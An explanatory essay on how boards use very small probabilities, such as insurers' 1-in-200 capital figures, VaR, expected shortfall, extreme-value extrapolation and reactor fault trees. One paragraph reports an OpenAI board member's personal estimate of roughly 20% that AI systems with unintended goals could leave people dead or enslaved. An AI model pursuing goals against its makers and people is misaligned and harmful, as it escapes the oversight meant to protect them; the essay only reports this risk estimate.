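# Very small probabilities and board decisions about catastrophic risk

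## What a very small probability tells a board

Companies that could suffer a rare but ruinous loss usually describe the danger to their directors with a very small probability. A director of an insurance company might read in the board papers that a loss big enough to wipe out the company's capital is a 1-in-200-year event. At the same meeting, the board must vote on a plan to sell far more hurricane cover. It is not obvious how the figure should affect the director's vote. Two hundred years is longer than most companies last, the plan runs for five, and probably nobody on the board has lived through such a loss. Actuaries, regulators and risk managers have argued for years over whether numbers like this help directors to decide.

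### What a board decides and what a regulator decides

A board consists of the directors who oversee a company and are legally answerable for its major decisions. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that publishes principles of corporate governance, says boards should guide strategy, oversee major capital spending and the purchase or sale of businesses, and specify how much risk of each type the company will accept. So the board can do more than approve or reject the hurricane plan as it stands. It could approve the plan with more capital behind it, buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers), cap the number of policies, or stop offering hurricane cover. A probability is worth including in the board's papers if it helps the board choose among these options.

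The OECD asks directors to act on a fully informed basis, with due diligence and care, and recommends protecting them against litigation when a decision made in that way turns out badly. Being informed takes work. Under Solvency II, the insurance regime that the EU adopted in 2009, the board is ultimately responsible for compliance, according to *The Standard Formula* (2024), a guide by the law firm Skadden. Conventus Law says this role includes challenging the assumptions behind the capital figure. In the Bank of England's *General insurance stress test 2017 feedback*, supervisors also encourage boards to learn the limits of the models that insurers use for natural catastrophes.

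A regulator uses the same figure for a different purpose. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), the text of Solvency II, makes protecting policyholders and beneficiaries the main objective of supervision. Truran and Khan (2026), in *Letter from Gareth Truran and Shoib Khan*, tell the heads of British insurers much the same. Neither aim requires every insurer to survive. Professional Adviser's *PRA will not operate 'zero-failure' regime for insurers* reported that the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's insurance supervisor, announced before it began work that it would allow insurers to fail if they did so without serious harm to policyholders. A regulator can therefore choose a probability as a policy setting for a whole population. In US flood regulation, officials settled on the flood with a 1% annual chance as a fair balance between protecting the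 public and regulating too strictly, according to the US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*. A board is responsible for only one company, so it cannot average that company's outcome with those of others.

### Four measures of a rare loss

Board papers often use four measures. A tail probability is the chance, over a stated period, of a loss at least as large as a stated amount. A return period is one divided by the annual probability, so "1 in 200 years" means 0.5% in any one year. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that, according to a model, the company will exceed only with a chosen small probability over a chosen period. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the cases beyond a stated percentile.

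Suppose the insurer holds £100 million of capital, and its actuaries simulate next year 1,000 times under two versions of the hurricane plan. With invented numbers, in millions of pounds, the six worst results might look like this:

| Simulated year | Loss under Plan A | Loss under Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 140 | 900 |
| 2nd worst | 130 | 200 |
| 3rd worst | 120 | 130 |
| 4th worst | 110 | 115 |
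| 5th worst | 105 | 105 |
| 6th worst | 100 | 100 |
| **VaR at 99.5%** | **100** | **100** |
| **Expected shortfall beyond it** | **121** | **290** |

Under either plan, the loss exceeds £100 million in five of 1,000 simulated years. Both plans therefore have a tail probability of 0.5% for such a loss, a return period of 200 years and a 99.5% VaR of £100 million. A director who receives only those figures cannot tell the plans apart. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the five worst years, differs between them. In *What is a 1-in-200?*, a working party of UK actuaries (Heath, Campbell and colleagues, 2009) makes the same point about whole companies: two can have the same 1-in-200 loss but different average losses beyond it.

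The difference between the plans falls mainly on policyholders. Shareholders lose their whole stake once losses pass £100 million, and limited liability protects them from losing more. In the five bad years, Plan A leaves an average of £21 million owed to policyholders unpaid, and Plan B leaves £190 million. A board that thinks only of its shareholders therefore has little reason to care which plan it gets, but the choice matters a great deal to a supervisor whose job is to protect policyholders.

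But Plan B's expected shortfall depends heavily on how bad the modeller allowed the worst year to be, because a single simulated year supplies £180 million of the £290 million. In *Possible pitfalls of a 1-in-X approach to financial stability*, Brinley Codd and Gimber (2020), Bank of England staff writing in a personal capacity, suggest using expected shortfall because it describes the average bad outcome rather than the mildest one. They concede that it is as hard to estimate as any other figure for rare events.

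### One in 200, over time and across companies

Heath and colleagues list several readings of "1 in 200". One is that a company holds enough capital to survive 199 of the next 200 years. Another is that one in every 200 equally well-capitalised companies will fail in the coming year. They favour the reading that a company has enough capital to survive the next year with a probability of 199 in 200.

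If the annual probability *p* stays the same and each year's result is independent of the others, the chance of at least one such loss in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.005, that is about 5% over ten years, 14% over 30 years and 63% over 200. Over 200 years there is a 37% chance of no such loss and a 26% chance of two or more, so "once every 200 years" is a poor guide to what to expect. VC Public Works' *Frequently Asked Questions on Flood Statistics* (2007) works through the same calculation for a 100-year flood, which has a 39.5% chance of occurring during the 50-year life of a flood-control project. The US Geological Survey (USGS) and other agencies often give a flood's annual percentage chance instead. USGS's *Floods* explains that this wording reminds people that one rare flood does not make another less likely soon after.

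Directors also learn little about the probability from experience. Someone who sits on a board for nine years has about a 4% chance of seeing a 1-in-200-year loss. If the true probability were 1 in 50 a year, the chance would be about 17%, so about five directors in six would still leave the board without having seen one.

A regulator has to consider many companies at once. Among 100 independent companies, each with a 0.5% chance of exceeding its limit in a given year, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Professional Adviser put the number of British insurers at 1,000. If each held exactly the capital that a 1-in-200 standard requires, and the models were right, the regulator should expect about five insurers a year to have losses greater than that capital.

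The assumption that the companies are independent is doubtful. Heath and colleagues object to the one-company-in-200 reading because it leaves out events that hit a whole market at once, as the banking crisis had just done when they wrote. If the 100 companies are independent, a year in which five or more go over the limit should come about once in 6,000 years. If they have all insured the same stretch of coast, one hurricane can push that many over. The average is half a company a year over the limit in both cases, but the second case is far worse for the regulator. Each company's own figure is 0.5% either way, so its board may not notice the difference unless it asks whether its reinsurers and lenders would be in trouble in the same week.

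### Observed frequencies and degrees of belief

Some probabilities measure how often an event has happened. Hydrologists' flood probabilities come close to this, because hydrologists estimate them from the peak flow recorded at a river gauge each year. According to USGS, they need at least ten years of records and have more confidence in 30. But 30 years of records will rarely contain a 200-year flood, so hydrologists have to extend a curve beyond the floods that were measured. A degree-of-belief probability instead measures how confident someone is. For example, an engineer who gives an untried design a 1% chance of failure has no past failures of that design to count.

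The insurer's 0.5% combines data with judgement. Heath and colleagues cite a 2008 working party which found that there is too little relevant history to settle an estimate at the 0.5% level over one year. The modeller's prior beliefs therefore play a critical part, for instance in choosing which curve to fit and which data point to discard as a freak. Heath and colleagues also summarise a 2008 article by the economist Jesús Huerta de Soto, who went further. He argued that every insurer is unique and changes from year to year, so there is no class of similar cases in which to count failures. In his view, "0.5% probability of ruin" is a metaphor for "very slight".

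He is right that nobody has done the counting, but the figure can still be informative as a degree of belief. Directors can ask the person who holds that belief what evidence supports it and what would raise the figure to 2%. They need to know that the figure is a judgment, because 0.5% looks the same on the page whether someone counted it or judged it.

### Where boards meet these figures

Insurers' boards encounter very small probabilities most directly, because Solvency II sets required capital at the 99.5% VaR over one year. Two details in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, a page of the rulebook published by EIOPA, the EU insurance authority, matter for the hurricane plan. The requirement covers new business only for the following 12 months, and its operational-risk component excludes risks arising from strategic decisions, the kind that boards make.

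Banks also use VaR, often over a single day. Bank regulators have moved from the 95th percentile to the 99th and then the 99.9th, according to Danny Reviews' *Plight of the Fortune Tellers*, a review of a book by the risk specialist Riccardo Rebonato. In nuclear power and aviation, serious accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their probability reliably by counting them, so they use probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the probability of an accident from the probabilities of the failures that lead to it.

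Companies that release advanced AI models are a newer case, and some of the probabilities estimated for them are not small. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in September 2026 and sits on its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano has estimated a chance of perhaps 20% that, within a year, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend will leave people unable to live normally, because those people are dead or enslaved or because of the collateral damage. The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, in *Член на борда на OpenAI*, stresses that this is his personal estimate and not OpenAI's forecast. The figure is a degree-of-belief probability, with no past catastrophes of this kind to base it on.

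### Three questions in one dispute

People who argue about very small probabilities tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether anyone can estimate the figure, whether directors can understand it, and whether it would change what they do.

Rebonato objects to the estimation of very extreme percentiles, which he calls "meaningless". Actuaries Digital's *Uncertainty and actuarial thinking* (2021) agrees, and faults Solvency II for assuming more precision than is possible in an uncertain world and for placing an unreasonable responsibility on boards. Hydrologists object that people misread the figure, since "100-year flood" leads them to expect a century's wait. Rebonato also complains that the figure has too little effect, and thinks managers spend too much time measuring risk, according to another review of his book, Jackson's *Plight of the Fortune Tellers* (2017). Robert Childs,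 chairman of the insurer Hiscox, made a related point when he said that his industry already modelled catastrophes regularly and needed a practical dry run of one, according to Board Agenda's *Insurer stress tests do not go far enough to ensure industry future* (2015).

Hydrologists with a long river record can estimate a 100-year flood fairly well, and householders still misread the estimate. But even a poor estimate can be enough to settle a vote. If the hurricane plan is worth having only when the chance of ruin is below 1 in 10,000, the board can refuse it without finding out whether the true chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 300.

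An insurer can also have a figure without much idea of what it stands for. Moulder reported for the Bank of England that when UK supervisors asked general insurers to describe their own 1-in-200-year event, the answers varied widely, from natural catastrophes to runaway claims inflation and the failure of reinsurers. The variety alone proves little, because insurers face different dangers, but the descriptions were generally too thin for the supervisors to use in designing later tests. A director would also have had trouble using them to decide how to vote.

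Confusing the questions leads directors to treat an uncertain risk as if it were negligible. A director who calls a risk too small to matter claims to know roughly how large it is, and that nothing the board could do about it is worth the cost. One who calls the figure too uncertain to use doesn't claim to know either of these things, and someone who cannot say whether the chance of ruin is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 has no grounds for treating it as zero. Both directors may still vote to carry on as before. Christiano's 20% is hardly too small to matter, though a director could object that it is too uncertain to use.

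## Checking a figure drawn from past losses

The hurricane insurer has never had a 1-in-200-year loss to measure. Its actuaries estimated that loss from perhaps 20 years of claims, making a series of choices that a director can ask about. Banks estimate rare losses in much the same way. Anyone who objects that such a figure is too uncertain to use should be able to say roughly how uncertain it is, and much of that uncertainty can be calculated when the figure is drawn from past losses.

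### From 20 years of claims to a 1-in-200 loss

The actuaries first decide which losses to count. When Heath and colleagues wrote in 2009, insurers typically had less than 20 years of data, and a syndicate at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had at most 16. Over 16 years a company changes what it sells, the terms it offers and how it handles claims, so the older figures come from a somewhat different business. An actuary's colleagues may say to leave out the attack on the World Trade Center because "it can never happen again". But adding market disasters from before the company entered a line of business can double or triple the losses at the extreme end.

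Next the actuaries fit a distribution, a curve that gives a probability to losses of every size, including sizes that nobody has recorded. They choose a family of curves and adjust its parameters until it matches the record, for instance until it has the same average and spread. The 99.5% loss is the point on the curve with 0.5% of the probability beyond it. Reading off that point takes no judgement, but its position depends heavily on which family the actuaries chose, because they have little or no data on losses that large.

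The choice of distribution family can change the figure enormously. *Difficult Risks and Capital Models* (Frankland, Eshun and colleagues, 2013), a report by a working party of UK actuaries, describes the results when they fitted several families to the same history of UK share prices. Under the lognormal distribution, a common choice, even a 35% fall in a year was rarer than 1 in 200. Under the less familiar Pearson Type IV, the 1-in-200 fall was 75%. Danish share prices produced a similarly wide spread, but the families that gave the mildest and most severe results were not the same as for the UK. A board therefore can't rely on any one family to give the most cautious estimate every time.

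The actuaries then have to combine the risks. The insurer could lose money on hurricanes, on its investments and on reinsurers that fail to pay, but adding up the three 99.5% losses would assume that they all occur in the same year. Under one common method, two unrelated risks that each need £100 million of capital together need √(100² + 100²), or about £141 million. Frankland and colleagues simulated the same two risks with lognormal losses and got £121 million, though neither calculation is mistaken. In another of their examples, four partly related risks together need £581 million by the first method. When they assumed a much stronger tendency for extreme losses to occur together, the requirement rose to £652 million, although each individual risk was unchanged.

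According to Frankland and colleagues, insurers tend to concentrate on the parameters and how to fit them, but the choice of which risks to model, and of the overall framework, usually has a larger effect. In one case study, modellers reduced more than a million inputs to about 100 risk factors. A director who asks will probably receive a long document on why the company assumed a particular volatility, but may get much less on which risks the modellers left out.

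### How much a clean record can prove

A director can avoid fitting curves by counting the years, *n*, that the insurer has gone without a loss above its limit. If the annual probability of such a loss is *p* and the years are independent, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The director can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a cutoff of approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

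After 20 clean years the upper bound is about 14% a year (the shortcut, which is slightly too high for short records, gives 15%). The record is therefore consistent with a true probability of 1 in 200 or 1 in 8. To bring the bound down to 0.5%, the insurer would need about 600 years without a loss above the limit, or about 950 years with one such loss. Banks that work at the 99.9% level would need 3,000 clean years.

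Insurers that cover the same coast tend to have their bad years together. Pooling ten years of data on 60 of them gives 600 company-years, but these may be little more informative than ten years of data on the coast.

The bound limits what counting disasters can establish, but it gives no reason to think that the true probability is high. An actuary who estimates 0.5% after 20 years without a disaster may well be right, but the absence of disasters is not enough to support that figure. In practice, the support has to come from the sizes of the smaller losses and an assumption about how they relate to the large ones.

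### Two curves that agree until it matters

Two standard curves show how much work that assumption does. The normal distribution is the familiar bell curve. The Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom is also a symmetrical hump, but it has fatter tails, meaning that it gives more probability to extreme results. After scaling both to have the same variance, the losses at each percentile, in standard deviations above the average, are:

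| Percentile | Return period, for annual data | Normal | Student t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 years | 1.64 | 1.36 |
| 99% | 100 years | 2.33 | 2.62 |
| 99.5% | 200 years | 2.58 | 3.37 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 years | 3.09 | 5.90 |

At the 95% (1-in-20) level, the normal curve gives the larger loss, so a director who compared the two curves only there would think it the more cautious choice. At the 99.9% (1-in-1,000) level, the Student t loss is nearly twice as large as the normal one. If the insurer's annual result averages zero with a standard deviation of £30 million, a loss that uses up its £100 million of capital is a 1-in-2,300-year event under the normal curve and roughly a 1-in-190-year event under the Student t.

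Statistical tests of whether a curve fits do badly on short records. Frankland and colleagues drew 20 data points at a time from a known distribution, fitted a wrong one to them and counted how often a standard test rejected it. When the data came from a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the fitted curve was normal, the test rejected the normal curve only 17% of the time, and a more sensitive test rejected it 22% of the time. The standard test would have rejected even a correct curve 5% of the time. With 200 points or more, it still often rejected none of the five distributions they tried. A modeller's report that the chosen curve "was not rejected" therefore gives the board very little evidence that the curve is right.

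### Estimation error when data are plentiful

Trading desks have much more to work with than insurers do, because prices move every day. Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, measured how far estimates can stray even so. They took daily returns on actively traded US shares from 1926 to 2014 and cut them into separate samples of 300, 1,000 and 5,000 days. In each sample they estimated the 99% one-day VaR by historical simulation, which uses no fitted curve: with 300 days, the estimate is roughly the third-worst loss in the sample. They then reshuffled blocks of days to make many alternative histories, repeated the estimate on each, and recorded the range that contained 99% of the results. Taking the original estimate as 1, the average ranges were:

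| Days of data | 99% VaR | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.65 to 1.49 | 0.63 to 1.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 to 1.35 | 0.69 to 1.35 |
| 5,000 (20 years) | 0.84 to 1.20 | 0.80 to 1.24 |

A bank that reports a VaR of £10 million from 300 days of prices can't distinguish it from £6.5 million or £14.9 million. The true VaR for real share prices is unknown, so Danielsson and Zhou also ran 20 million simulations from distributions whose true VaR they knew. With 300 days of data and very fat tails, the estimates ranged from 39% too low to almost two and a half times too high. With 50 years of daily data, they were within about 10% of the true value.

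Both sets of results concern a one-day loss that should occur two or three times a year. By comparison, a 20-year run of annual results has only about a 10% chance of including a 1-in-200 year. Insurers have more information than their annual totals, such as individual claims, but the comparison gives some idea of how much harder it is to check their figures.

Danielsson and Zhou also worry about people who benefit from a low estimate. Under the Basel rules for banks, supervisors check a 99% VaR by counting the days in the past 250 on which losses exceeded it. They expect two or three such days, and a bank with up to four stays in the green zone. Danielsson and Zhou calculate that a bank with a typical portfolio could report about 5% less risk than it has and still keep its chance of a green result at the level the rules intend. A bank could understate its risk by more if its portfolio had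 fatter tails, which gives banks a mild incentive to hold the risks that are hardest to see. Even a bank whose losses exceed its VaR on 2% of days, twice as often as it claims, has about a 44% chance of landing in the green zone. Grochola and Schluetter (2023) cite evidence that banks choose and calibrate their models to make their risks look smaller. A supervisor checking a 1-in-200-year figure would have to wait centuries to make a comparable count.

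### AIG and Fortis

Frankland and colleagues compared the figures that the American insurer AIG and the Belgian-Dutch group Fortis had published for the end of 2007 with the two companies' losses in 2008, the year of the financial crisis.

| | AIG | Fortis |
|---|---|---|
| One-year VaR stated at end-2007 | $14.5bn to $19.5bn | €17.6bn |
| Stated frequency of a larger loss | 1 in 2,000 years | 1 in 3,333 years |
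| Loss during 2008 | 99.3bn | €28bn |
| Frequency of that loss, on a normal curve | 1 in 4 × 10⁶² years | 1 in 40 million years |

The working party prints AIG's loss in euros, but AIG reported in dollars, and the calculation treats the two amounts as the same currency. To get the bottom row, the actuaries assumed that each company's stated VaR was a point on a normal curve, worked out the implied standard deviation, and calculated how many standard deviations the actual loss was from the average. AIG's loss was about 17 standard deviations away, even using the higher of its two figures.

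It doesn't follow that AIG suffered an event that rare. If the same method is used with a Student t curve instead of the normal, the AIG loss becomes a 1-in-260,000-year event and the Fortis loss about a 1-in-13,000-year event. So the bottom row depends mostly on the assumed curve. Brinley Codd and Gimber recall a similar remark by the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, who said in August 2007 that the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. Under the Student t, a single such day would come about once in 300 years of trading, which is still too rare for several to occur in a week.

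The comparison has two weaknesses. Frankland and colleagues picked two companies because they had needed state rescues, and among thousands of company-years, some company will have a 1-in-2,000 year by chance alone. A reported loss is also not quite the quantity that a capital model estimates. Neither weakness explains a loss five times the stated figure. The working party accepts that extreme bad luck is possible in theory but thinks the models left out risks that turned out to be important, either by oversight or deliberately.

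They illustrate this with an invented company that holds €10 billion against a 1-in-200 loss and loses €20 billion. Fitting a better curve to past losses would not have fixed any of the three problems behind the shortfall. The company's earthquake model assumed that policies start evenly through the year, when many started in January. The model also left out a clause in the reinsurance contract that capped payouts from a single event. After the modellers had finished, the company bought some highly rated securities that became nearly worthless.

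### Whether to extrapolate at all

Some critics think the whole exercise is misconceived. Riccardo Rebonato, whose objection to extreme percentiles came up earlier, describes in *Plight of the Fortune Tellers* how regulators borrowed methods that traders had built for short periods. According to *Risky business*, a review of the book in Physics World, the methods suited losses that happen one day in 20, and regulators stretched them to periods of years and to the 99.97th percentile. The reviewer adds that events at that percentile happen two or three times in 30 years, which is true of daily losses. An annual loss at that percentile happens once in about 3,300 years, the frequency Fortis gave for its own figure.

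Rebonato does not reject all such estimates. Jackson lists four things that, in his view, determine how well past data can support a figure: how often the data arrive, whether the process has stayed the same, how rare the event is and how far ahead the forecast reaches. An estimate of a one-day trading loss at the 95th percentile does well on all four, while an estimate of an insurer's one-year loss at the 99.5th does badly on most of them. When a forecast draws less on data, Rebonato wants the forecaster to rely more openly on judgement, using the Bayesian method of stating a prior belief and revising it as evidence comes in. Physics World's reviewer liked his account of the problem but was uneasy about his solution, since few economists have a record that would justify trusting their priors. The unease is fair, although an actuary who picks a lognormal curve also relies on a prior belief,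 possibly without disclosing it.

Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, goes further and calls the 99.5% one-year standard, which corresponds to a once-in-200-years loss, a fallacy. He points out that insurers that merged and replaced their computer systems in the late 1990s have about 15 years of archived data, while 200 years ago Europe was just coming out of the Napoleonic Wars. His main argument is that ordinary ups and downs carry no information about disasters, just as a radio signal's high frequencies carry none about its low ones. For example, a 50% fall in the stock market might set off a panic that takes it down 80%, and very large losses would then be more common than any smooth curve implies. Or the authorities might suspend trading and inject money, and falls beyond a certain size would never happen. Fifteen years of data from ordinary markets can't show which of these is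 right, and no one will live long enough to prove a 200-year figure wrong.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximum values, gives a mathematical basis for continuing the curve, so Frezal overstates his case when he denies that there is any. One of its theorems is that, for a very wide range of distributions, the losses above a high enough threshold follow roughly the same family of curves, the generalised Pareto. For fat-tailed losses, this implies as a rule of thumb that a loss *k* times rarer is larger by a factor of *k* to the power 1/α. The tail index, α, is lower when the tail is fatter. If the insurer's 1-in-10-year loss is £30 million, its 1-in-200-year loss is 20 times rarer, which gives £134 million for an α of 2, £81 million for an α of 3 and £63 million for an α of 4.

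The theorem gives the family of curves, but the modeller still has to choose the threshold and estimate α from the losses above it. Heath and colleagues, who summarise a 1997 paper on the method by the statistician Alexander McNeil, report that choosing the threshold is the main practical difficulty and that the largest loss on record strongly affects the result. McNeil suggested deleting that loss, or adding an invented larger one, and fitting the curve again. A board could ask for this test without knowing the theory. If adding one plausible hurricane moves the 1-in-200 loss from £80 million to £130 million, the directors learn that the figure depends heavily on a single event.

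The theory also assumes that the same causes produce moderate and extreme losses. A gale and a hurricane damage roofs in broadly the same way, so the assumption is reasonable for part of the insurer's business. It is much less reasonable for Frezal's panic or a bank run, where people behave differently once losses pass a certain point. A director judging an extrapolated figure might do best to ask what would have to happen for the company to lose that much, and whether the data already include a smaller event of the same kind.

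Brinley Codd and Gimber, the Bank of England staff who argued for expected shortfall, describe how a percentile can be fragile even with a fair number of observations. In the 31 years to August 2001 there were 109 fatal terrorist attacks in the United States, and the attack at the 95th percentile killed three people. Adding one more month of data, which includes the attacks of 11 September, raises the 95th percentile to 13 deaths, still a tiny fraction of the number who died that day. An average over the worst 5% of attacks would have come closer to that death toll, but it would also have jumped far more when the month was added.

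They also argue that confidence in a model can help cause the loss that the model rules out. In the 1980s investors bought "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling automatically as prices fell, partly because a new pricing formula seemed to make it safe. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, and US regulators later found that this automatic selling played a significant part. In 2003 Japanese banks with similar VaR models all sold government bonds when prices became more volatile. Even a board with good estimates of its own risks may underestimate what happens when its competitors use the same model and reach their limits at the same time.

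### What the figure is still good for

According to Heath and colleagues, before insurers calculated capital from their risks, the British market accepted roughly three times the legal minimum as adequate, almost regardless of what a company insured. By that standard, the hurricane insurer's Plan A and Plan B would have needed much the same capital, and so would a bicycle insurer with the same legal minimum. A modelled figure at least rises when the company takes on more risk. It also puts hurricanes, bonds and lawsuits on a common scale, so a board can see which uses the most capital and compare this year with last.

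Comparisons of this kind can be right even when the model's figures are well off. If the model understates every extreme loss by 30%, the total will be too low, but the directors will still rank their options correctly, and a plan that appears to double the company's risk will in fact double it. The comparison becomes unreliable when the error differs between the things compared. A plan to sell more hurricane cover moves the company from business where it has many past claims to business where it has few, so the understatement probably grows along with the risk.

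Comparison between companies is more doubtful. *Internal models a reinsurance perspective*, from the European insurers' trade body, Insurance Europe, argues that companies' own models measure a reinsurer's risk most accurately and are the best basis for comparing companies. The trade body has an interest in this view because its members want to keep using their own models, but they also know their contracts better than any supervisor does. However, Frankland and colleagues reproduce a comparison of seven models of how long people live, each used to forecast next year's value of the same pension. A value of 12.5 was below the average forecast in two of the models and beyond the 99.5% extreme in two others. Two insurers with identical pensioners could therefore publish very different 1-in-200 losses by using different models.

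Most of the people who have measured these errors still want boards to receive the figure. Frankland and colleagues consider risk models necessary but recommend wariness about the results. Danielsson and Zhou advise treating a risk estimate as one noisy indication among several, rather than trusting it blindly or dismissing it entirely. They want companies to run more than one method and to state the error range alongside the estimate, which academic journals require but regulators generally do not. For the hurricane insurer, the board paper might then read "£100 million, or anywhere from £65 million to £180 million under the other curves we tried".

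### Getting the figure into decisions

Regulators have tried to make these models influence the people who run insurers. Under Solvency II, an insurer must pass a "use test" before it can calculate its required capital with its own model. The PRA's *Use Test*, the British version, requires an insurer to show that the model is widely used and plays an important role in its governance, including its decision-making. The PRA also requires results detailed enough to distinguish lines of business, categories of risk and major business units. Ireland's *Regulation 132 Use test* makes the board responsible for keeping the model appropriate.

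The rule is meant to help catch errors, since managers who rely on a model for pricing and bonuses are more likely to notice when it is wrong. But prices depend mainly on average losses, so an insurer could comply by running its whole business on the model's averages, without any director ever acting on the 1-in-200 figure.

Heath and colleagues suggest that something like this happens. They describe business decisions as focused on return periods much shorter than 200 years. They also reckon that people asked for a "reasonably foreseeable" disaster will come up with something closer to a 1-in-20-year event, because a working memory covers only 20 to 40 years. These are practitioners' observations rather than the results of a survey of directors. Brinley Codd and Gimber note a similar choice by economists at the International Monetary Fund, whose "growth at risk" assessments typically focus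 on the 1-in-20 bad outcome for an economy.

Directors can at least check a 1-in-10 or 1-in-20 figure against experience. Twenty years of records should contain about two 1-in-10 years, and a director who serves for nine years has a 61% chance of seeing at least one. But these figures can be a poor guide to rarer losses. In the table of the two curves above, the normal looked safer than the Student t at 1 in 20 but far more dangerous to rely on at 1 in 1,000. A board that looked only at 1-in-20 losses could not distinguish a company that loses £50 million in a bad year and can never lose much more from one that loses the same amount in a bad year but could lose everything.

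A board can use the more reliable figure without forgetting the rarer one. Heath and colleagues mention a 2007 proposal by three other actuaries to replace the 1-in-200 event with a combination of more frequent ones, such as two 1-in-15 events. Directors can picture each of these, and if the two are independent, both will occur in the same year about once in 225 years. If they tend to occur together, the pair is more frequent than that, so it is worth asking how they are related. Danielsson and Zhou propose estimating the average loss in the worst 10% of days and multiplying it by 1.5 to approximate the 99% VaR. In their simulations with 300 days of fairly fat-tailed data, this narrowed the range of estimates from 0.64–2.16 times the true value to 0.69–1.46. The multiplier will be wrong for some portfolios, but it is easier to see and challenge than the tail of a fitted curve.

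### What regulators changed

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, has retreated furthest from banks' own models in operational risk, the risk of losses from causes such as fraud, lawsuits and system failures. From 2004 its standards let banks use their own models to estimate a one-year 99.9% loss from as little as five years of internal data, supplemented by other banks' losses and by judgement. Five years without such a loss would show, with 95% confidence, only that its annual probability is below about 45%. In 2016 the committee proposed to withdraw these models. It argued that they were too complex and that banks' methods varied so widely that nobody could compare the results, which had weakened confidence in capital ratios generally. In December 2017 it settled on a replacement, a formula based on a bank's income and, unless national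 regulators decide otherwise, its average losses over ten years. The formula does not estimate an individual bank's 99.9% loss.

For market risk, the committee kept banks' own models but changed the measure from 99% VaR to 97.5% expected shortfall, mainly because VaR does not reflect the size of losses beyond the percentile. The two measures often give similar figures. For a normal distribution, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34, and for the fat-tailed Student t, expected shortfall is only about 11% higher than VaR. When the change was still a proposal, Danielsson and Zhou found that expected shortfall at 97.5% is harder to estimate than VaR at 99% unless the tails are thinner than those of any stock in their data. The one practical advantage they saw was that banks would find expected shortfall harder to manipulate. Expected shortfall is also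 difficult to check against actual losses, and the committee's new rules still use VaR for that check.

Countries have adopted the changes for banks at different times. The European Union has applied the new operational-risk formula since January 2025, but the European Commission postponed the market-risk rules until January 2027. In 2026, an EU bank with its own market-risk model therefore still calculates capital from a 99% VaR. Britain has also postponed its version of the Basel package until January 2027, while Canada and Japan adopted the market-risk rules in 2024. The rules for insurers have changed less. The EU's amendments to Solvency II, which take effect in January 2027, keep the one-year 99.5% VaR, and Britain kept it when it wrote its own version of the regime.

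## Checking a figure built up from component failures

An insurer that has never had a 1-in-200-year loss can estimate one by extending a curve drawn through its smaller losses. A power company cannot estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown this way, because it has no record of smaller meltdowns. Probabilistic risk assessment starts instead from records of lesser failures, such as pumps that stuck and generators that failed to start, and it can produce figures far smaller than 1 in 200.

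### Multiplying along a path and adding up the paths

Engineers start with the outcome they fear and list the events that could set it off, called initiating events. Suppose a company's reactor loses its outside electricity supply once in ten years. The core keeps producing heat after shutdown, so the cooling pumps still need power. The plant has three backup generators, any one of which could run the pumps, and each fails to start one time in 100.

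The engineers then draw an event tree, which branches at each generator according to whether it starts. Only the path on which all three generators fail ends in a meltdown. Multiplying the figures along that path gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one meltdown in 10 million years.

The 1 in 100 comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. A generator might fail because its battery is flat (0.4% of the time), because no fuel reaches it (0.3%) or because a mechanic has taken it apart (0.3%). Any one of these is enough, so the engineers add the probabilities. When a failure requires several things to go wrong together, the engineers multiply their probabilities.

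Analysts repeat the calculation for every other initiating event they consider important. If a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and each of two emergency pumps fails one time in 100, that path also has a probability of 1 in 10 million a year. Together, the two paths have a probability of 1 in 5 million a year. A real reactor has too many paths to list, so analysts must decide which to leave out. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) puts the number of paths at perhaps billions.

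### One cause, three failures

Multiplying the failure probabilities of the three generators assumes that the failures are independent. But the generators may share a fuel delivery, a basement and a mechanic. Suppose that one generator failure in 20 has a cause that disables all three. Then all three fail on 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000, of the occasions when the plant needs them, and the core melts about once in 20,000 years. That is 500 times as often as the calculation that assumed independence, although each generator is as reliable as it was in that calculation.

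The shared cause also affects what the board should spend money on. A fourth generator in the same basement, using the same fuel, would make almost no difference to the chance of this kind of meltdown, though it would make the meltdown 100 times rarer if the failures were independent. Moving one of the existing generators to higher ground, with its own tank and its own mechanic, would make the meltdown more than 80 times rarer. The engineers may be unsure whether the shared fraction is 2% or 10%, but moving a generator is the better choice either way.

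### The Reactor Safety Study

A US government study in 1957 put an upper limit on the damage from a large reactor accident, but nobody then thought it possible to estimate the probability of one. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission set out to estimate it, in a project led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, an official at the commission, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

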